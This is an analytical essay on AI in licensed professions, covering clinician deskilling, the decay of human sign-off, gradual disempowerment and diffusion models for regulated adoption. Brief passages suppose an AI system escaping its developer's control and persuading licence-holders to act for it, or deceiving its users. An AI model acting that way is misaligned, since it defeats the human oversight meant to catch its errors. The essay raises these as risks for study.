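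Another reason for caution is that, after AI was introduced, doctors in the study found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients when they used it. They had found them in 28.4 per cent without AI a few months earlier. Randomised trials have found that AI raises detection, so either the loss of skill was large enough to cancel that benefit, or the patients or working conditions had changed. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination stayed the same.

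Budzyń and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same comparison, which is that if AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, randomised trials that use those days as a control group exaggerate its benefits. In reply to critics, they fairly described their work as hypothesis-generating. A trial that randomly assigned some doctors to use AI and others never to use it would answer the question much better.

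In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more hopeful reading. When a tool reliably handles part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to other parts. A doctor might spend less effort scanning for growths and more on reaching every part of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when AI fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it.

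Doctors who have never learned to work without AI may be a bigger problem. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", in which trainees fail to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught them. The Polish study included only experienced doctors, so it provides no evidence about trainees. But experience protected radiologists against wrong advice, so a profession that stops producing experienced people would gradually lose that protection.

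In the AMA's 2026 survey, 88 per cent of doctors were concerned about skill loss from AI, a figure that includes any level of concern, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*. Seventy per cent worried about current students and junior doctors, but only 28 per cent about themselves. The survey measures concern rather than actual skill loss, and people are poor judges of their own decline.

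### Auditors, judges and lawyers

Almost all of this evidence comes from medicine, and other professions may make different mistakes. In an experiment published in 2022, Benjamin Commerford and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted a company's estimates. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. They trusted the AI too little, which would help a company trying to hide inaccurate estimates.

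Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a computed risk score for some arrested people and not for others. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions about bail. We cannot infer from one judge and a simple points-based score how courts would respond to a language model that writes a persuasive draft ruling. Some citations invented by AI have reached courts, so lawyers' checks can fail, but nobody knows how many others lawyers caught first.

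### How a signature can outlast the check

Formal authority can survive after the other two conditions have failed because AI gets better. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the human corrects, and w the share of right outputs that she wrongly overrules. The final error rate is

E = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. A doctor corrects 40 per cent of its errors and wrongly overrules 1 per cent of its right answers. The final error rate is 6.9 per cent, so her check cuts errors by almost a third. A new version is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases. If the doctor works as before, the final error rate is 1.6 per cent, which is worse than the AI alone. The AI now makes so few errors that she introduces more than she corrects.

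The hospital then has a good reason to discourage the clinician from overruling the system. She also has a reason to defer to it, since juries may punish her for rejecting a correct warning. The law still requires her signature, so she keeps signing. After some years of agreeing with nearly all of the system's recommendations, she is likely to read less carefully and to be out of practice. Others may not notice, because patients are doing well and every form is complete.

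The formula's weakness as a guide to safety is that it treats all errors as equal. A fault that affects every patient on the same drug, or a system that deceives its users, could do more harm in a week than scattered mistakes do in a year. A hospital that looks only at average accuracy might abandon the one check that could stop such a failure. The hospital could test whether the check still works by planting errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans.

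### Gradual disempowerment

The same thing could happen to a whole society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. A state that depends on its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a reason to educate them and respond to their demands. Companies need workers, who also spend their wages as customers.

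If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, these reasons would weaken. A state that taxed AI companies' profits instead of wages would depend less on its citizens' goodwill. Companies that profited from replacing people could use that money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues think people might at first grow richer while their influence shrank. In the worst case, they could eventually struggle to afford land, energy and food.

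The argument depends on AI continuing to improve until it can replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while people were better at many important tasks, institutions would still need them. But the assumption does not require a sudden jump in capability, and AI has so far kept improving.

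### Whether licensed professions would slow the process

Licensed professions look like an obstacle to gradual disempowerment. As long as the law reserves prescriptions, rulings and audit opinions for people, society has to train and pay people to provide them. Those people can also refuse, as when a judge rejects a warrant or an auditor declines to sign false accounts. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, even before it can, but a student who knows the law will still require a doctor in 15 years has more reason to start medical school.

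Kulveit and colleagues would reply that they expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose to competitors that give AI more control. Licensing weakens this pressure within a country because it binds every clinic, so none can undercut its rivals by doing without a doctor. The pressure then comes from outside the profession. Patients can ask a chatbot, businesses can take disputes to a country with faster automated arbitration, and companies can lobby for exemptions.

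Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence because institutions cannot function without them. Licensing rules make people necessary only in law, and a legislature can repeal those rules. Licensing therefore protects people's influence only while they have enough of it to keep the rules in place, though it could still delay the loss of that influence.

Nominal approval weakens the protection further. Suppose one doctor signs off on work that ten used to do. The other nine have no say, and the one who remains has less bargaining power than she appears to. If she refuses to sign and cannot treat the patients herself, they go without care, and the public will probably want to abolish the signature requirement. A doctor who can still do the work has more power, because she can refuse the AI's decision and offer a better one. The third condition therefore matters politically as well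 as medically.

Licensed professions that met all three conditions could slow gradual disempowerment, but mainly in their own fields. Most people have no licence to protect their work. A country could keep capable human doctors and judges while AI took over its factories, media and much of its civil service.

### Which dangers a professional could stop

Professional oversight works best against harm that cannot happen without a signature, prescription or ruling.

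| Danger | Must a professional approve it? | What a capable professional could do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or fraudulent prescription | Yes | Refuse to prescribe or dispense |
| False company accounts | Yes, if the company needs an audit | Withhold a clean opinion |
| Mass automated evictions or detentions | Yes, where the law requires a ruling | Reject cases, given time to read them |
| Software that treats a group of patients unfairly | Often, but one case at a time | Little without statistics on many patients |
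| Cyberattack on a hospital | No | Keep treating patients without the computers |
| Engineered pathogen | No | Recognise and report early cases |
| Developer loses control of an AI system | No | Refuse its requests for reserved acts |

A careful doctor can miss bias in software because each decision looks reasonable on its own. Sánchez describes a commercial system that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost and treated that as a measure of illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, so the system picked too few Black patients. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of those chosen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Researchers found the problem only by comparing almost 50,000 patients, which a doctor looking at one patient's record could not do.

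The most severe dangers mostly bypass the professions. If a system escaped its developer's control, laws reserving certain acts for licence-holders would limit what it could do directly in medicine or the courts. It could still try to persuade a licence-holder to act for it, and the doctors in Pakistan followed wrong advice even though nobody was pressing them to.

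## Diffusion models: how to include professional regulation in a forecast

A forecast of AI in a licensed profession needs two separate numbers: the share of organisations ready to let AI act alone, and the share of work in which the law allows it. Standard diffusion models have only one. If a rule limits how much AI can do alone while more organisations become ready to allow it, use can jump when the rule is removed. A model fitted to the years of low use would miss that jump. Firms and experts have predicted general AI use fairly well over short periods, but those forecasts are of little help in predicting how much AI will be allowed to do alone.

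### The Bass model

In 1969 Frank Bass, an American professor of marketing, published a model for forecasting sales of new goods such as colour televisions. Forecasters still use it widely. Its equation is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of potential adopters who have adopted so far, and dF/dt is how fast that share grows. The factor 1 − F is the share who have not yet adopted, each of whom adopts at a yearly rate of p + qF. The constant p is the rate at which they would adopt if nobody else had, perhaps because of a sales visit or a journal article. The term qF is the influence of earlier adopters, which grows with their number.

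Suppose p is 0.02 and q is 0.4, which are close to typical values for consumer goods. About 2 per cent of hospitals adopt in the first year, most of them on their own initiative. By the time half have adopted, the rest are adopting at a rate of 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 22 per cent a year, which adds 11 points a year to the total. Growth then slows because few hospitals are left. The full curve is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t))

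With these numbers, half of hospitals adopt within about 7.4 years and 90 per cent within about 12.5. The model assumes that every potential adopter eventually adopts, so a forecaster who expects some hospitals never to adopt must exclude them from the number of potential adopters.

### Models with thresholds

In a threshold model, each organisation adopts once a certain number of others have, and that number varies between organisations. The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the idea in 1978 using the example of a crowd that might riot. Among 100 hospitals, for example, the first might adopt even if no others have, the second once one has, the third once two have, and so on up to the last, which needs 99. The first hospital's adoption then leads the second to adopt, which leads the third to adopt, and so on until all 100 have adopted.

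Now suppose the second hospital's lawyers become slightly more cautious and want to see two adopters first. The first hospital adopts but no others follow, so adoption stops at 1 per cent instead of reaching 100. The average threshold has barely changed, so a Bass model based on the average hospital would predict almost the same curve for both groups.

A threshold model suits a profession in which courts judge negligence by custom, while the Bass model better suits a product that spreads by word of mouth. Researchers can rarely tell which model is right from the total number of adopters over time, because a threshold model produces an S-curve like the Bass model's if the thresholds cluster around an average. To tell the models apart, they would need to know when each organisation adopted and how many other adopters it could see at the time.

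Under either model, a forecaster cannot infer readiness from a list of tasks that AI can do. Bick and colleagues found that scores based on such lists explain only about half of the variation in workers' use of generative AI.

### A ceiling, a chance of repeal and a liability term

To add regulation to a diffusion model, let R be readiness, the share of organisations that would delegate a reserved task to AI if the law allowed it. Let D be the share of that task that organisations actually delegate. For simplicity, assume that all organisations are the same size and that each delegates the task entirely or not at all.

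A legal ceiling, K, limits D. D equals readiness, R, until R reaches K, and then stays at K however many more organisations become ready. A ceiling of 5 per cent could represent a state that lets a few named companies run trials and forbids everyone else. Each year there is a chance, h, that the state lifts the ceiling. If h is 10 per cent, the average wait is ten years, but about 35 per cent of such rules would last longer.

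Liability affects readiness itself:

dR/dt = (p + qR + c(R − R*))(1 − R)

Here c is the strength of liability, and R* is the level of readiness at which liability switches from discouraging delegation to encouraging it. This assumes that others can observe readiness, for example through trials or use in other states. Below R*, an organisation that delegates stands out and fears being sued. Above R*, an organisation that refuses to delegate has to justify its refusal. Some legal scholars expect this reversal in the standard of care.

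If R* is 25 per cent and c is 0.06, half of organisations are ready after 9.8 years instead of 7.4. A stronger liability effect can stop the process. If c is 0.2, fear of lawsuits outweighs all the reasons to adopt while readiness is below 5 per cent. Above that level, readiness grows by itself, and past 25 per cent it grows faster than it would without liability. A subsidised trial covering 10 per cent of hospitals could therefore start a process that the market never would. The Bass model in this form behaves much like a threshold model.

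The model's least realistic assumption is that h is constant, since legislators do not repeal rules at random. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) models a policymaker who weighs lobbying by health care providers against the value of AI to patients. Providers support AI that assists their paid work but oppose it once it can replace that work. Better AI could then lower h while raising readiness, which would make the wait for repeal longer and the eventual jump in adoption bigger. The paper is theoretical and does not establish how strong this effect is in practice. Patients and insurers may also push harder for repeal as they see the benefits they are missing.

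Past changes in licensing could give a rough estimate of h. Each American state decides whether nurse practitioners may treat patients and prescribe without a doctor's supervision. Over roughly four decades, a little over half have allowed it, or about 2 per cent of the remaining states a year. At that rate, the average wait would be 50 years. This is only a starting point, because nurse practitioners are a licensed profession with their own lobby, and AI companies may have more or less success.

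### An illustrative example: ten years behind a ceiling

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the model works and do not predict anything. We again use p = 0.02 and q = 0.4, with no liability term. A state rule holds delegated authority at 5 per cent for ten years. Meanwhile, hospitals use AI for advice, read about trials elsewhere, and install the software they would need. Readiness follows the ordinary Bass curve, so about 76 per cent of hospitals are ready when the state lifts the rule.

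The official figure stays at 5 per cent for about eight years before the change. The share ready to switch is then 75 per cent, but contracts and training would take time. If a ready hospital takes a year on average to switch, AI would be handling about half of the work a year after the change.

If hospitals outside the permitted group instead begin to prepare only when the rule is repealed, and learn nothing from those that had permission, the adoption curve starts from zero and about 2 per cent of the newly permitted hospitals adopt in the first year. The law is the same in both cases, as is the official record up to the day of repeal.

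In a third, intermediate case, hospitals prepare during the ban but are influenced only by the delegation they can see, which the law holds at 5 per cent. The peer effect then stays at 0.4 × 0.05, and about 32 per cent are ready after ten years. The size of the jump therefore depends heavily on whether using AI for advice prepares an organisation to delegate. A clinic whose doctors already accept AI drafts of every renewal may need little more than permission, while one without electronic records would have to start almost from nothing.

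The effect of lifting the rule also depends on when it happens. If readiness follows the ordinary curve, 25 per cent of hospitals are ready after five years, 76 per cent after ten and 96 per cent after fifteen. If the rule were lifted at year five, regulators could probably follow the resulting rise case by case. Lifting it at year ten would affect three times as many hospitals at once.

### Why a national average looks smooth

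Suppose fifty states of equal size all start with this rule, and each has a 10 per cent chance of lifting it in any year, independently of the others. Hospitals in every state become ready along the ordinary curve, and each switches as soon as it is ready and its state has lifted the rule.

| Year | States that have lifted the rule | Delegated share where the rule has gone | Delegated share where it remains | National average |
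|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 5% | 13% |
| 10 | 65% | 76% | 5% | 51% |
| 15 | 79% | 96% | 5% | 77% |
| 20 | 88% | nearly 100% | 5% | 88% |

The national average never rises by more than about 9 points in a year, even though a state that lifts the rule in year ten goes from 5 to 76 per cent. About two states lift it that year, and each adds only 1.4 points to the average. States that lift the rule early, in year two for example, climb gradually because few of their hospitals are ready.

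An analyst with only the national figures would see an ordinary S-curve and might tell a state medical board to expect gradual change. That would leave the board unprepared, because no state that repeals late follows the national average. The national curve is also smooth only if states act separately. A change in Medicare payment or a federal court ruling could trigger adoption in many states at once, and the national figure would then jump too. The large Medicare fee rise for mammography software affected the whole country in this way.

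*The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (2025) used the Census Bureau's business survey to compare AI use across states and industries, and found clear early adopters among the states when national use was about 7 per cent. But the survey measures whether a business uses AI at all. To model delegated authority, a forecaster would need the same comparison for particular reserved acts, such as prescription renewals.

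### What to measure

Six measurements would tell a forecaster most about a particular profession.

| What to measure | Why the model needs it | A practical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved acts | They determine how much work the ceiling covers | Share of working time spent on acts that only a licence-holder may perform |
| Who bears losses | It sets the strength of liability and when it changes sign | Supplier contracts, insurance exclusions, premiums and settled claims |
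| Payment rules | They affect how many organisations want to delegate | Whether insurers or clients pay for work that no human performed |
| Cost of checking | It determines how much delegation saves over advice | Minutes a professional spends on each AI output, and errors caught |
| Digital readiness | It limits how fast an organisation can switch | Share of records that the AI system could read and update |
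| Informal use | It can reveal readiness that official figures miss | Anonymous staff surveys and checks of network traffic |

Interviews can help interpret these figures. The people Yu and colleagues interviewed described obstacles other than the risk of a lawsuit. One said judges might avoid AI because a wrong decision could become a "political liability" if they later ran for office. Others said that some tools did not fit into existing work, which is a particular problem for clinicians who are already exhausted. A forecaster who counted only malpractice claims would miss both obstacles.

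Informal use is the hardest item to interpret. A hospital where half the doctors secretly paste notes into a chatbot may be ready to delegate, or it may be unprepared because it has no working controls. Informal use also makes the ceiling less meaningful. If doctors approve AI decisions without reading them, the official share of delegated work stays at 5 per cent although the real share is much higher. Part of the jump recorded when the rule is removed would then be delegation that was already happening.

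### Firms' forecasts of their own use

The Census Bureau's survey provides the best record of short-term forecasts, because the Bureau asks businesses both whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months. According to Allen, about 9 per cent of businesses said at the beginning of 2025 that they planned to use AI, and about the same share were using it by the end of June.

Later forecasts are harder to check. In the last results under the old question, about 10 per cent of firms used AI and 14 per cent planned to within six months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). The Bureau broadened the question before those six months ended, so nobody can tell whether that forecast was right.

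*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 reported a use rate of 18 per cent under the broader question and expected it to reach 22 per cent within six months. The U.S. Census Bureau found a rate of 19.8 per cent in early May, as the earliest of those six-month periods was ending, and 24.6 per cent by early October. Firms as a group were therefore right that use would rise, but may have expected it to reach 22 per cent a few months too soon.

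Sector forecasts also seem to have been too high, though the published figures allow only a rough check. In May 2026, 39.7 per cent of information businesses used AI and about 42 per cent expected to within six months. The figures were 33.9 and about 39 per cent in finance and insurance, and about 14 and 17 per cent in retail. Neither use nor expectations had changed significantly in these sectors since December. If the December expectations were close to those in May, use in May fell short of them by about 2 percentage points in information, 5 in finance and insurance, and 3 in retail. The Bureau changed the question again in October, so the May forecasts will be hard to test.

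The total can also be correct when many individual forecasts are wrong. If 100 firms plan to start using AI, but only 50 do and another 50 start without having planned to, the total is still right. A stricter test would compare each firm's forecast with its own later answer. The Bureau could do this because it surveys the same firms several times a year.

### What executives expect in three years

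Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that 69 per cent of firms in four countries used AI and 75 per cent expected to within three years. The Bass curve in the example would rise from 69 to 75 per cent in about eight months, so the executives seem to think that many of the remaining firms will not adopt AI soon, if ever.

On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent over three years and cut employment by 0.7 per cent, although about nine in ten had seen no effect on either so far. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25 per cent, while employees in the United States expected employment to rise by 0.5 per cent. These forecasts run to around the end of 2028, so they can't yet be checked against outcomes. The disagreement between executives and employees is a reason to give neither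 group's view much weight until then.

### The expert panel's forecast for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of 339 AI experts for forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10 per cent. The median expert gave a 75 per cent chance that the share would be at least 9 per cent.

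The institute gave the experts a wrong starting figure, telling them that AI assisted with 2 per cent of work hours. That estimate came from an early version of a study. A later version put the figure for November 2024 between 1.6 and 6.6 per cent, with a midpoint of 4.1. After the correction, an expert who had forecast 18 per cent as an absolute level might still give that answer, but one who had reached it by expecting a ninefold increase would now say 37 per cent. The forecast is therefore less informative than its precise median suggests.

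So far the outcome is broadly consistent with the panel's forecast. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work* reports that the share of work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 6.3 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, a page on a play-money prediction market, quotes the panel's intermediate forecasts as 4 per cent for 2025 and 8 per cent for 2027. The 2025 forecast was probably a little low, given the corrected starting point, and the 2027 forecast looks plausible. Traders in that small market think a figure above 20 per cent in 2030 is more likely than not.

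We cannot tell from these early figures where use will level off. A Bass curve with p set to zero can pass through both 4.1 and 6.3 per cent whether its ceiling is all work hours or only 15 per cent of them. In mid-2030, it reaches about 18 per cent with the higher ceiling and about 12 per cent with the lower one. Choosing between them requires evidence about the ceiling, such as how much work the law reserves for licensed professionals or how much involves lifting patients.

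One of the panel's forecasts does concern delegated authority. The median expert expected driverless vehicles to provide 20 per cent of American ride-hailing trips in 2030. A robotaxi company needs permission to operate and pays for many of its accidents, so robotaxis resemble licensed work more closely than office chatbots do. They also spread city by city, so a national share could hide sudden changes in individual cities. Bengio and colleagues cite the panel when they say driverless vehicles will still be in limited use in 2030, so the two should not count as independent predictions.

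### Three to five extra years for health care

Bengio and colleagues also write that medical AI systems which match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need three to five more years before widespread use, because regulators have to approve them, clinics have to integrate them and doctors have to learn to use them. By comparison, coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release.

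The only source cited for the health care figure is *Why Is AI Adoption in Health Care Lagging?*, a 2022 article by Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis for the Brookings Institution, an American research group. The article came out before ChatGPT, so it cannot reflect how quickly doctors took up chatbots. One article about why health care was behind is also weak evidence for a general number of years. The estimate is best read as a rough guess about diagnostic tools of that period.

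Adoption has been slower than this estimate in some past cases and faster in others. Mammography software was still rare three years after approval and became common only after Medicare paid more for it, while hundreds of Chinese hospitals installed DeepSeek within months. The estimate doesn't account for payment or for the difference between a tool that advises a radiologist and one that replaces her reading.

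How a forecaster uses the figure matters as much as whether it is right. Adding four years to the start of a Bass curve delays the same gradual rise, whereas a four-year legal ceiling keeps adoption flat and then lets it jump if hospitals prepare in the meantime. With the numbers in the example, about 17 per cent of hospitals would be ready after four years of preparation. If the curve started only then, 2 per cent would adopt in the following year.

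### Models without tested parameters

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It found that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods against, and that influential models lack independent validation. Models that also link capability to social change therefore rest on parameters that nobody has validated against outcomes. Nobody has validated the values of p, q, c and h for a regulated profession either.

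Survey answers show how uncertain the link is. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap reflects how long experts expect deployment to take, but question wording alone can shift such dates by 10 to 15 years. The estimate for full automation was also 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted only a year before, which makes it a weak basis for deciding when a medical board should be ready.

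Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the future would change under different decisions. These suit regulated work particularly well. An expert could estimate the chance that a state will let AI renew prescriptions by 2030, and separately the share of renewals that AI would handle a year after the state allows it. A single forecast for 2030 combines the two, so it can be wrong because the expert misjudged politicians, clinics or both.

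### Data for estimating the regulated model

The most useful data would come from states that change the same rule at different times. Researchers would record the date of each change and the monthly share of renewals issued without human approval before and after it. States that kept the rule would provide a comparison. To estimate readiness, researchers would also have to survey clinics before the change, since clinics asked afterwards may exaggerate how prepared they were.

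*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) covers some of this with quarterly figures for separate groups of occupations. The series for business and financial occupations had seven observations by the second quarter of 2026, too few to estimate p, q and a ceiling reliably. Like other worker surveys, it can also miss work delegated entirely to AI.

Anthropic's usage records come closer to separating advice from delegation. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of conversations in which users handed Claude a complete task rose from 27 to 39 per cent in eight months. Among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, 77 per cent of use was automated. These figures could help estimate how fast organisations become comfortable with delegation, though they don't show that Claude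 acted without approval.

The liability term is particularly hard to estimate. When it is multiplied out, it lowers p by c × R* and raises q by c, so the result is another Bass curve. Fitting that curve to adoption data therefore can't show whether hospitals were copying their peers or fearing lawsuits. To separate the two, an economist would need to compare states where courts defer to medical custom with states where courts ask what is reasonable, or find insurers that changed their terms at different times.

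### Where the model could mislead

States that lift a rule early may differ from the rest. Appel and colleagues found that Claude use in Utah was 3.78 times what the state's population would suggest, second only to Washington, DC. Utah was also the first state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. If enthusiasm for AI caused both, a fast rise in Utah would overstate the effect of repeal in a more reluctant state. This mistake is easy to make because the model treats readiness and repeal as independent.

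The equations also don't allow for organisations to stop using AI. Hospitals abandoned Sedasys, and Utah can end a trial at any time. After a jump in use, a serious accident could cause an equally fast drop, and fear of lawsuits could return in places where most clinics had adopted AI. A forecaster could add a yearly rate of abandonment, but there is even less evidence for its value than for p and q.

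AI will change during a ten-year wait. A model fitted to the tools of 2026 treats hospitals as deciding repeatedly about the same product, but the product available in 2036 may do far more and need less checking. Better AI could raise both p and q, and it could also turn professionals against repeal. Running the model with several values of each and reporting the range would be more honest than publishing one curve.

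Forecasts can also change what they predict. A state medical board that expects 76 per cent of clinics to switch at once might raise the ceiling by 10 points a year instead of removing it, so the jump would never happen. Critics would then count the forecast as wrong, although it had served its purpose. A fair test would compare that state with one that removed the same rule in a single step.
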